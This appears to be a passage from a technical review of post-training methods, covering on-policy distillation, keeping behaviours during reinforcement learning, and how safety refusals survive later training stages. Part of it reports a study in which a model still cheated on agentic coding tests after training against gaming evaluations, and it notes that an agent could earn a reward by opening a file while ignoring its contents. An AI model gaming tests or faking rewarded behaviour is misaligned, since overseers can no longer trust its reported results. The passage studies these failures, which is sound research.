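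Thinking Machines Lab uses SFT first to make new behaviour possible, then on-policy distillation. Its distillation method scores each token without counting the token's effect on later ones, so a token that leads an agent into error is not penalised for the mistakes that follow. The lab found no practical benefit from counting these later effects.

### Results and costs

The lab first trained an 8B Qwen3 base model on 400,000 teacher-written examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. By extrapolating the SFT curve, the lab estimated that SFT would need about two million examples to reach the same score. It also estimated that distillation used 9 times less computation than SFT, or 30 times less when the computation for generating the teacher's examples is included.

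Neither figure includes the first 400,000 examples, and the lab did not run the larger SFT experiment. The estimate assumes a 32B teacher, but the lab used an 8B teacher that performed slightly better, so the estimate is conservative in that respect.

The Qwen team's results, which inspired the experiment, compare the two methods without this extrapolation. From the same starting model, RL reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability. In another of the lab's experiments, a base model took 70 steps of RL to reach a level that a fresh copy reached in fewer than 10 steps of distillation, but the teacher was the RL-trained model, so the RL had to be done first.

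### Restoring a behaviour lost in later training

An earlier checkpoint can serve as the teacher for a behaviour that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-8B, which it trained on internal company documents. It measured the model's knowledge of the documents and its performance on IF-eval, a test of instruction following.

| Model | Knowledge of the documents | Instruction following |
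|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The distillation used general chat prompts and recovered four of the six lost points, while knowledge of the documents also improved. But the chat data had already prevented most of the damage, so the published results do not show whether distillation could have restored the model that fell to 45%.

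The lab also found that training on a model's own outputs isn't enough to preserve a behaviour. Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after SFT on its own unfiltered answers. On average, training on those answers would leave the model unchanged, but each batch differs slightly from the average and moves the model. Once the model has moved, the saved answers come from an older version of it, and the errors can accumulate. A fixed teacher that scores fresh rollouts can correct this drift.

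Restoring an old behaviour can also erase newer ones. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, took a 1.5B model that RL had improved at maths and distilled it from its own pre-RL checkpoint. The model lost essentially all the improvement. The same happened when the teacher was a 7B model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student.

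The company assistant kept its new knowledge, perhaps because the chat prompts had little to do with the documents. In the maths experiment, the prompts exercised the skill that RL had improved. A developer restoring a behaviour should therefore choose prompts that call for it, then check whether the model has kept what it learned after first acquiring that behaviour.

A student does not always inherit all of its teacher's damage. In Nie's experiment, the student distilled on-policy from the harshly trained checkpoint kept more of the base model's general ability than its teacher did. This may be because the teacher supervised it only on contexts the student generated, where the teacher was less damaged. Or the student may not have fully copied its teacher, although their contexts had moved about equally far from the base model's. The experiment is too small to separate these explanations,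 and the maths result shows that a student can inherit a teacher's weakness almost completely.

### When the teacher is a poor guide

Training on the student's contexts may move the mismatch to the teacher, which must score text it would never have written. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a 4B student counts the ice cubes in a hot frying pan without accounting for melting. The teacher solves the problem correctly by itself, but when it scores the student's response, it penalises the phrases that lead to the error and not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

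The lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low reverse KL means that the teacher also assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But in a bad context, the teacher can assign high probability to bad behaviour. If a transcript contains the same failed search ten times, the teacher may assign high probability to an eleventh and barely penalise the loop.

Experts can still be useful when they continue from contexts a student wrote. In the expert-corrections experiment, the 32B student succeeded in 36% of its training attempts alone, while attempts with an expert takeover succeeded 62.3% of the time. A developer can run the same test by letting the teacher continue from a sample of the student's states. If the teacher does no better there than the student, its labels and scores for those states deserve little trust.

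Long rollouts make the problem worse. Li and colleagues report that the teacher's signal becomes less reliable deeper into a rollout, and that instability starts in the late tokens and spreads to earlier ones. Even teachers that failed to improve the student tended to give correct rollouts a higher total reward, but the student could not learn from this overall difference through token-by-token updates.

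Shorter rollouts avoid the least reliable tokens, and Thinking Machines Lab found that distillation works reasonably well with short rollouts. But an agent that must check a file at its fortieth tool call will not learn to do so from rollouts that stop at the tenth. Starting short rollouts from states saved late in a task would cover that decision, although the teacher would still have to interpret a long and unfamiliar history.

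A teacher may also reason too differently from the student. Li and colleagues distilled two 4B teachers with broadly similar scores into a 1.7B base model. One was a standard Qwen3 model. The other was a base model trained with RL, and its likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's. The student learned more from the RL-trained teacher. With the standard teacher, the overlap eventually caught up, but the student's accuracy did not.

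Li and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is brief SFT on the teacher's rollouts before distillation, which increases the initial overlap between the two models' most likely tokens. The second is to use prompts from the teacher's own post-training data. Those prompts also make the student's outputs much less varied, so they recommend mixing in others. The overlap rose from 72% to 91% in their successful runs and stagnated in failing ones, so developers can track it as an early warning of failure.

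### Teachers that know the answer

Some developers give the teacher information that the student lacks, such as the reference answer. In self-distillation, for example, a model that has seen the answer may score rollouts that the same model produced without it. This can cause the hidden-information problem that Ortega and colleagues described. A teacher that knows which folder holds the settings file may assign searching for it a probability of 0.02. A student that searches half the time then receives an advantage of about −3.2 for searching, although that is the right action when it doesn't know where the file is.

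The same could happen to checking and reconsidering steps in a long solution, since a teacher given the answer has little need for either. A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reported that a teacher with privileged information can reduce performance on long reasoning by up to 17% in relative terms.

First-error correction is open to this problem too, because the teacher sees the correct answer when it looks for the mistake. Lyu and colleagues show a trajectory in which the student was asked which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. The student answered with an Ivor Novello Award, which members of the band, Deep Purple, had received. The reference answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, so the teacher replaced the student's last step with a search for that. The student then finished correctly, and the correction passed the check. But the question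 gives no reason to prefer one honour over the other, so training on this step teaches the student a guess that happened to match the reference answer.

A developer can use the answer only to locate the mistake, then ask the teacher to write the correction without it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher can score the same rollout with and without the extra information. If the two scores for a token differ greatly, the teacher's preference probably depends on something the student can't know, and the developer can leave that token out of the update.

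### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on access to the teacher. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens, which developers of closed models often do not provide. Lyu and colleagues add that the teacher and student usually have to come from the same model family. The expert-action methods need only text from the teacher, so they also work with closed models.

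| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities available, short rollouts, the student sometimes takes the wanted action | On-policy distillation |
| An earlier checkpoint still has the behaviour | On-policy distillation from that checkpoint |
| The student almost never takes the wanted action | Expert labels, or SFT before distillation |
| Long episodes in which the student soon gets stuck | Taking turns, or an expert takeover |
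| Expert text is expensive, but episodes are cheap to continue | First-error correction |
| Running the student is too expensive | Demonstrations with realistic artificial mistakes |

Running the environment can be a bigger constraint than running the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's maths run used about 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each, or roughly 300,000 in total. That is manageable for plain text, but if each rollout were a 20-minute coding task, the run would take about 100,000 hours of container time. The coding experiments used far fewer samples, and taking turns was already ahead of distillation at 3,000.

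Taking turns also requires calling the teacher at every turn. An expert takeover skips the student's turns, but its failed episodes produce no training data. First-error correction uses few teacher tokens but must rerun the rest of the task after each correction.

Suppose the file-checking agent's teacher is a closed model and a typical episode has 40 tool calls. The developer could first have the expert take over just after the student's own search prints a fragment of the settings file, keeping the failed searches in the context and training only on the expert's turns. The updated student will search differently, so the developer would then collect a second set of takeovers from its episodes. If the updated student reaches the unread file as often as before but still doesn't open it, more takeovers at that point make sense. If it no longer reaches the file, the takeovers have to begin earlier.

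## Protecting a behaviour while reinforcement learning runs

An agent that reliably opens the settings file in its own rollouts can still lose the habit during RL, and the GRPO update shows how. With $R_k$ for the reward of rollout $k$ in a group of $G$, the update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x), \qquad A_k=\frac{R_k-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

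The advantages $A_k$ in a group always add up to zero, which matters for any behaviour that few of the rollouts contain.

### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose eight rollouts reach the same unread file, and the agent opens it with probability $p$. Six rollouts pass the final tests and earn 1, while two fail and earn 0. Each passing rollout has an advantage $A$ of about +0.58, and each failing one has about −1.73. A rollout that opens the file contributes $(1-p)A$ to the gradient on the logit for opening, and one that edits immediately contributes $-pA$.

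If none of the eight opens the file, the pushes add up to $-p$ times zero, so the group has no direct effect on the decision, whichever rollouts passed. But the same weights also produce every other token, so updates from those tokens can make opening the file less likely, and nothing in the group counteracts this.

If only one rollout in a group opens the file, the total push equals that rollout's advantage, which is +0.58 if it passed and −1.73 if it failed. If opening the file doesn't affect the result, the rollout passes three times in four, so on average the small upward pushes cancel the large downward ones. In a single training run, however, a few early failures could make opening the file so rare that most groups contain no example of it.

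Developers can add a push of their own in several ways.

| Protection | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty toward the SFT checkpoint | The checkpoint's habits in general, in states the model still reaches | It also slows useful changes |
| Reward for the behaviour | The chosen behaviour, while it still appears in rollouts | It needs a reliable detector, and the model may go through the motions |
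| Replayed demonstrations or a joint SFT loss | The demonstrated actions, in the demonstrator's contexts | It pulls the model toward the rest of the expert's style |
| Replayed rollouts | What the model did earlier, in its own contexts | Old successes may no longer suit the current model |

### A KL penalty toward the SFT checkpoint

The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the reverse KL between the current policy and the SFT checkpoint from the reward. If training converges fully, and two actions differ only in the reward they lead to, then

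$$\frac{\pi(\text{open})}{\pi(\text{edit})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{open})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{edit})}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{open}}-R_{\text{edit}}}{\beta}\right)$$

The table applies this to a checkpoint that opens the file 60% of the time. The smaller $\beta$ comes from the experiments in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025).

| Extra reward for editing immediately | Opens the file, $\beta=0.05$ | Opens the file, $\beta=0.5$ |
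|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 50% |

The penalty defends well against drift, but a weak penalty won't preserve a behaviour once the reward favours dropping it, and a strong one also blocks progress. For example, suppose the checkpoint chooses a useful new action 1% of the time, and that action raises the reward by 0.5. With the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.05, the action would end up above 99%, but with $\beta$ at 0.5 it would reach only about 3%.

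The KL penalty does little to protect rare behaviours. Dropping an action that had probability $p_0$ adds only $\log\frac{1}{1-p_0}$ to the KL, which is 0.92 for an action at 60% and 0.05 for one at 5%. The penalty also applies only in states that current rollouts reach, so it cannot directly preserve what the agent would do with a file it no longer finds.

Chen and colleagues found that GRPO produced similar gains and similar forgetting with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They measured accuracy on whole tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty would have preserved a particular habit.

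### Paying for the behaviour

A bonus rewards the one behaviour the developer cares about. In the group above, a bonus of 0.2 for opening the file would raise the advantage of a successful careful rollout from 0.58 to 0.94. If all eight rollouts pass, the bonus raises that advantage from zero to 2.65, almost regardless of its size, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the bonus is the only difference in reward. For the same reason, a tiny penalty for each extra step would give the one careful rollout an advantage of −2.65 when all eight pass.

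A bonus for opening the file has no effect on a group in which no rollout opens it, so the bonus has to start while the behaviour is still fairly common. The agent could also earn the bonus by opening the file and ignoring its contents, and the rate of opening would still look excellent. Giving the bonus only when the later edit is consistent with the file's contents would be safer, though harder to check automatically. In the clinical agents, credit for useful questions raised the number of questions in one task and only delayed the loss of question-asking in another.

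### Keeping demonstrations in the update

Repeating SFT after RL can lower a model's performance. In *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a 7B maths model's average score fell from 49.4 after RL to 37.4 after the subsequent SFT. Several groups have therefore kept the demonstrations in training while RL runs.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, propose a method called CHORD, which adds the two losses together:

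$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

In ordinary SFT followed by RL, $\mu$ is 1 during SFT and 0 during RL. Replaying a batch of demonstrations now and then amounts to raising $\mu$ periodically.

Training on a demonstration that opens the file pushes up the logit for opening with a gradient of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to opening it. This push is largest when the behaviour has nearly vanished from the rollouts, which is also when RL gives no help. But it applies only in the demonstration's context, so the mismatch with the contexts the model reaches in its own rollouts remains.

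CHORD has two versions. CHORD-µ lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, then holds it there. CHORD-φ keeps $\mu$ fixed, at 0.1 in the main runs, and multiplies the loss on each expert token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that token. This weight is small for very improbable tokens, because training on them can disrupt what the model already does, and for near-certain tokens, because more training on them makes the model overconfident. The table shows the resulting push toward a demonstrated action, before multiplying by $\mu$.

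| Current probability of the action | Plain SFT loss | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.081 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

CHORD-φ should therefore be able to maintain a behaviour that is still fairly common, but it can hardly bring back one that RL has already removed.

The experiments used a 7B Qwen2.5 model for maths and a 3B Llama model for tool use, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

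| Method | AMC (maths) | MMLU-Pro | Tool use | Tokens per maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 52.1 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 1,423 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 44.6 | 77.2 | 1,322 |
| Highest-scoring SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 51.3 | 76.1 | 4,830 |
| CHORD-µ | 60.8 | 43.3 | 77.6 | 6,081 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 56.2 | 78.5 | 2,444 |

CHORD-φ scores best in all three tests, though its margin over the strongest SFT-then-RL run is modest. That run started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest test score, and Kang and colleagues found that such a checkpoint may not be the best place to start RL.

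Answer length is the closest measure here of an imitated behaviour. Answers from DeepSeek-R1, the expert, averaged 6,132 tokens, and those from the original Qwen model averaged 659. After brief SFT the student wrote 9,966 tokens per answer, but RL cut that to 1,322, about the same as RL without any SFT. Starting from the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint, RL cut the length only from 8,442 to 4,830. CHORD-µ ended almost exactly at the expert's length. Joint training evidently can preserve an expert's habit during RL, and in this case it kept the verbosity along with whatever was useful. Zhang and colleagues regard this wholesale copying as a flaw and added the token weights because of it.

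SRFT uses each demonstration both in an SFT loss and in a group with eight rollouts, where the demonstration receives its own advantage. The SFT loss has weight $0.5\,e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy, and the loss that reinforces the model's own correct rollouts has weight $0.1\,e^{H}$. When $H$ is 1, these weights are 0.18 and 0.27. As the model becomes more certain, they approach 0.5 and 0.1, so demonstrations gain influence late in training, whereas CHORD-µ fades them out.

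Putting a demonstration in the group helps most when the rollouts fail. If all eight rollouts fail and one demonstration succeeds, the demonstration's advantage is about 2.8. But if all eight pass without opening the file, a demonstration that opens it gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and only the SFT loss still trains the model to open the file.

Fu and colleagues report that their method averaged 59.1 on five maths benchmarks (59.5 in another of their tables), compared with 54.5 for SFT followed by RL. On three benchmarks outside maths, the averages were 62.5 and 54.6 respectively. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered the method's maths average to 55.1, and fixing the weight on correct rollouts at 1 lowered it to 56.2, so its performance depends considerably on the balance between the losses.

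### One target for demonstrations and rollouts

In October 2026, *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (CBPO) replaced the two losses with one. It gives every answer a target for how much more or less probable the answer should be than under a fixed reference model:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's own answers, which CBPO estimates from 24 samples per question before training starts. Training then minimises the squared distance from the target. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Each correct answer should then become about 2.8 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and each wrong one about 0.4 times as probable. The answers can come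 from any source, so demonstrations, fresh rollouts and old rollouts can share a buffer. Wrong answers are useful too.

If training meets these targets, two equally rewarded ways of solving a problem keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model, which protects against drift in the same way a KL penalty does. The targets also limit imitation, because a correct demonstration that the reference model would almost never write should become only 2.8 times as probable and so remain very unlikely. CBPO used the original Qwen3 model as its reference, but a developer who wants to keep a behaviour learned in SFT would presumably have to use the SFT checkpoint.

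The paper compares CBPO with SFT followed by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and adds CBPO's components one at a time. The figures are changes in percentage points for a 1.7B model, averaged over four maths benchmarks.

| Added ingredient | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| The shared loss, with matched demonstrations and rollout budget | +0.13 | −0.68 |
| Wrong demonstrations | +0.33 | +1.40 |
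| The reference model's answers | +0.38 | +1.65 |
| Replay of older rollouts | +1.49 | +2.07 |
| Total | +2.33 | +4.44 |

Replay contributed most, and merging the losses made almost no difference by itself. Replay could also protect a behaviour, because rollouts from early in RL still contain it and come from the model's own contexts. This is a guess, however, because the experiment measured only whether answers were correct.

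The published error ranges look too small. On AIME 2025, accuracy varies by about 0.05 points across five training runs, or about half of one answer out of 960. Random sampling alone should cause more variation than that, even if the five models were identical.

### The dispute over mixed methods

Many papers have claimed that mixing demonstrations into RL beats SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues argued in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026) that several of them had compared their methods with a broken baseline.

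They found two bugs in widely used training software. Developers often split a batch into smaller pieces and add up the gradients before updating the model. The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, which passed only the first piece's gradients to the optimiser when the optimiser was kept in CPU memory instead of on the GPU. The second bug averaged the loss within each piece before averaging across pieces, so a token in a piece with 1,000 answer tokens counted four times as much as one in a piece with 4,000.

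Fixing both bugs raised a 7B model's average after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0 on six benchmarks, with most of the gain coming from the first fix. The DeepSpeed bug weakened the SFT baselines but not the mixed methods, which ran on other software. Early versions of that software also had the averaging bug, which Limozin and colleagues corrected in the mixed methods they re-ran. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than in comparable papers. The SFT model averaged 48.3 with SRFT's published settings and 53.8 with better ones.

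The table compares the corrected baselines with published results for SRFT and for HPT, which switches to SFT when all the rollouts for a question fail.

| Method | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 7B, other subjects | Llama 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

On maths, this removes most of the published case for mixed methods over the ordinary sequence, though SRFT still leads on the other subjects. Limozin and colleagues attribute the striking Llama gap to the model's weak start in maths. In a mixed method, RL contributes little until the model produces correct rollouts, whereas in the ordinary sequence SFT supplies that ability before RL begins.

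Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each. Both scored below their published maths results, LUFFY by 3.8 points. The figures for SRFT and HPT come from the original papers, which used a different prompt template for Llama. Limozin and colleagues also acknowledge that a mixed stage might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT checkpoint.

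They list CHORD among the methods whose baselines may need auditing but did not test it. CHORD starts from a model that already follows instructions and uses 5,000 demonstrations, while their experiments start from base models and use about 46,000, so their conclusion may not apply to CHORD. CBPO's like-for-like comparison is consistent with their conclusion, since the shared loss and the two-stage sequence performed almost equally.

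The dispute concerns only accuracy, so it offers limited guidance on protecting a behaviour. One result from the corrected pipeline may still be useful. With 50 RL steps instead of 500, the maths average was 55.6, only 1.4 points lower. Shorter RL gives a behaviour less time to drift, but this run also used a learning rate five times as high, which encourages drift.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

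There is good evidence that models forget less under RL than under SFT, so a developer might hope that RL needs no extra protection. Chen and colleagues trained models on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on the others, which included maths and two safety tests. The answers used for SFT came from a 70B Llama model. These are the results for an 8B Llama model, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

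| Trained on | SFT, gain | SFT, drop elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They then looked for the cause by removing parts of GRPO. Dropping the KL penalty mostly made no difference. REINFORCE, an older RL method that does not compare rollouts within a group, learned less but also forgot little in most tests. They therefore turned to the training data. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new answers from the model at the start of each epoch removed most of it. The answers apparently have to come from a recent version of the model, which fits Thinking Machines Lab's finding that a model can get worse from SFT on its own saved outputs.

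SFT makes an expert's unfamiliar text more probable by taking probability away from other outputs, while RL reweights answers the model already gives. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which one peak of a distribution represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the model starts with two peaks, reverse KL moves one to the new task and leaves the other nearly intact, while forward KL takes probability from the old one. When the model starts with only one peak, reverse KL forgets slightly more of the old peak than forward KL does (0.70, compared with 0.64), so its advantage depends on the model having a separate peak that can move to the new task.

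*RL's Razor* (2025) also finds that RL forgets less than SFT, and connects forgetting to the KL divergence between the trained model and the initial one. Chen and colleagues found that this connection did not always hold in their experiments, so a small KL divergence does not prove that a model has kept what it knew.

None of this guarantees that a particular behaviour will survive. The drop is an average over five tasks, and would be zero if one task lost ten points while the other four gained 2.5 each. More importantly, the average covers only tasks the model did not train on. Opening the settings file is part of the task RL trains the model on, where careful and careless ways of working compete for the same reward. On-policy training concentrates its changes in the states where the model chooses between them. Hu and colleagues' High model lost nine-tenths of its tool use while training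 entirely on its own rollouts.

### Carrying a behaviour into later stages

Protecting a behaviour during one RL run may not be enough when several stages follow. Zhao and colleagues use the term "behavioural consolidation" for preserving useful behaviour across stages and models, and consider distillation its clearest form. They argue that many current pipelines use distillation mainly to carry behaviour forward, not to shrink a model. This is an interpretation of how developers design their systems. A distillation stage shows that developers expected to lose some behaviour, but a retention test is needed to determine whether they kept it.

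In cross-stage distillation, checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers for a later model. For the file-checking agent, the checkpoint from just before RL could score rollouts on tasks with an unread settings file, and the RL checkpoint could score the rest. Both sets of tasks involve writing code, so the older teacher could erase coding skill that RL has added. Li and colleagues' maths experiment showed that an older teacher can erase RL gains in this way. Using the older teacher only on the tokens where the agent decides whether to open the file would reduce that risk.

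The teacher also limits how often the student will show the behaviour. If the older checkpoint opened the file 60% of the time, a student that matches it perfectly will do the same, so developers who need 95% need a better teacher. They also have to start on-policy distillation before the behaviour becomes very rare, because the method is too weak to restore it after that.

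## Checking safety behaviour at every stage

A developer who protects one habit during RL can lose another that nobody was measuring. Safety behaviour is especially easy to lose this way because ordinary tasks seldom call for it. An RL run on 50,000 maths and coding problems may not contain a single request the model should refuse. The reward then does nothing to preserve refusals, and scores on the same kinds of task won't reveal a loss. Even a test that includes risky cases may have too few to change the average noticeably, as with the clinical agent's seven high-risk cases.

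Developers also often teach and test refusals on short prompts, but a deployed model may encounter the same request after thousands of tokens of its own reasoning or dozens of tool calls.

### Unsafe answers across the OLMo 3 stages

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve public 7B checkpoints from the OLMo 3 family on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, sampling one answer per request. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help with the request. The last column gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled according to that benchmark's own judge, which follows different rules.

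| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

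In both branches, the big improvement came by the end of SFT, and unsafe answers became more common after DPO. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct branch then seems to recover almost completely. It gave 17 unsafe answers (3.9%), only four more than the SFT checkpoint's 13 (3.0%). When Latif and colleagues reran the SFT checkpoint with the same settings, it also scored 3.9%.

The other two columns are less reassuring. On AILuminate, the Instruct branch's unsafe rate doubled between SFT and RL, while the repeat run of the SFT checkpoint reached only 5.4%. SORRY-Bench's own judge showed a ten-point rise, compared with a half-point difference between the two SFT runs. The RL model may be complying more often without giving much more usable help, which would explain why the two judges' results differ. A developer who saw only the first column would have concluded that RL had preserved refusals.

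The Think branch was less safe than the Instruct branch at every stage, and its final scores were 3.7 points worse on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points worse on AILuminate. Learning to reason may be part of the cause, but the branches also differ in their training data and objectives. In the tests, Think models could also write up to 12,000 tokens, while Instruct models were limited to 1,024. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require training two copies of one checkpoint on the same requests, one with written reasoning and one without.

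Within a branch, the figures show when the unsafe rate changed, but not whether the method or its data caused the change. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT, suggest that the choice of RL task matters a great deal. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%, while the RL-Zero models' rates ranged from 10.3% after RL on instruction following to 55.7% after RL on general tasks.

### Refusals after reasoning and tool use

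Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison, because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues found more unsafe final answers with reasoning on at all four sizes they tested. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model, where chance could explain the difference. When they counted harmful help in either the reasoning or the answer, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points.

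*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports a change in the same direction on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers are scored from 0 to 1 for safety. With reasoning on, the 8B model's score for questions about deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Testing safety only with reasoning off is therefore not enough for a model that people use with reasoning on.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They trained it on documents about the rules, then with SFT, then with RL in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. Afterwards the model cheated less on single-turn tasks whose prompts revealed a flaw in the grading. But on multi-turn coding tasks with tool use, where the tests contradicted the instructions, it cheated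 about as often as the original model.

No later training stage could have removed the rule, so it had not carried over from conversation to agent work. Only a test on agent tasks could have revealed this. The failure resembles stage mismatch, although the two tests differ in subject as well as in length.

### Which safe responses last

The wording of a refusal also affects how well it survives further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless requests. They varied only the responses to the harmful requests. Some copies learned fixed refusals, such as a stock apology, some learned the ordinary answers of an instruction-tuned model, and some learned natural responses that explained why the request was harmful.

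The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The last column is the share of safe answers after further SFT divided by the share before it.

| Model and safe response | After safety SFT | After further SFT | Safe share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 47% | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, natural | 29% | 59% | 58% |
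| Mistral 7B, fixed | 24% | 87% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 18% | 73% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B, natural | 11% | 70% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, fixed | 42% | 80% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 38% | 69% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, natural | 35% | 61% | 61% |

Every model ended up safest with natural responses and least safe with fixed refusals, but part of the advantage of natural responses came from starting safer. Qwen2.5 lost 30 points with natural responses and 26 with fixed refusals, and it lost the least with ordinary answers. None of the response types came close to preserving safety through training on purely harmless instruction data.

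Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal is an isolated pattern, easy to learn and easy to overwrite. In one test, models learned a fixed refusal as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within about 100 steps. Both produced much larger gradients than natural responses (norms of 59 and 54, compared with 7). Natural responses are more varied, more closely tied to the request and usually longer, so we can't tell from these measurements which property protects them from being overwritten.

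The original model's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's safety responses is a rough warning sign. Higher perplexity was associated with larger losses, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model's experiments, but only 0.28 when the researchers pooled the experiments. They recommend using perplexity to screen candidate responses, but not to replace a safety test.

A nearly perfect safety score is no evidence that a model will stay safe after further training, either. A Mistral model gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the requests after DPO on safety preferences, but to 75% after further SFT on harmless data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless data can weaken refusals when it trains a model to answer requests it was previously inclined to refuse.

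The later stage in these experiments was SFT, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that RL would have caused smaller losses.

### Supervised and RL safety training

Jia and colleagues argue that RL teaches reasoning models safety more dependably. They first fine-tuned two models on STAR-1, which contains 1,000 examples of safety reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The average AttaQ score rose by 0.39 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but by only 0.02 for Granite 4.0 Tiny, which has a different architecture. Granite started with a higher score and had less room to improve, yet the other model overtook it. The STAR-1 text was also less predictable to Granite, which fits the earlier evidence about demonstrations that don't suit the model being trained. Two other safety datasets barely helped the DeepSeek-distilled model, or made it slightly less safe in some categories.

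In RL, the model trains on its own reasoning rather than text from another source, and the reward covers the whole response. In an initial comparison on the DeepSeek-distilled model, SFT on STAR-1 improved safety and left maths accuracy about the same, while RL on the same dataset improved both. This compares the methods straight after training, so it doesn't show which method's safety gains last longer.

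RL can also fail to make a model safer. Latif and colleagues ran GRPO with a safety reward on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with safety instructions in the system prompt. When the model was tested without those instructions, 15.2% of its complete responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4% before training, even though the run had earned a higher training reward than the two alternatives they tried. One alternative, which tests random changes to the weights and stays close to the original model, was trained with the same instructions and cut the rate to 9.9%. Removing the instructions therefore does not fully explain GRPO's failure. The two runs also differed in their data and training budget.

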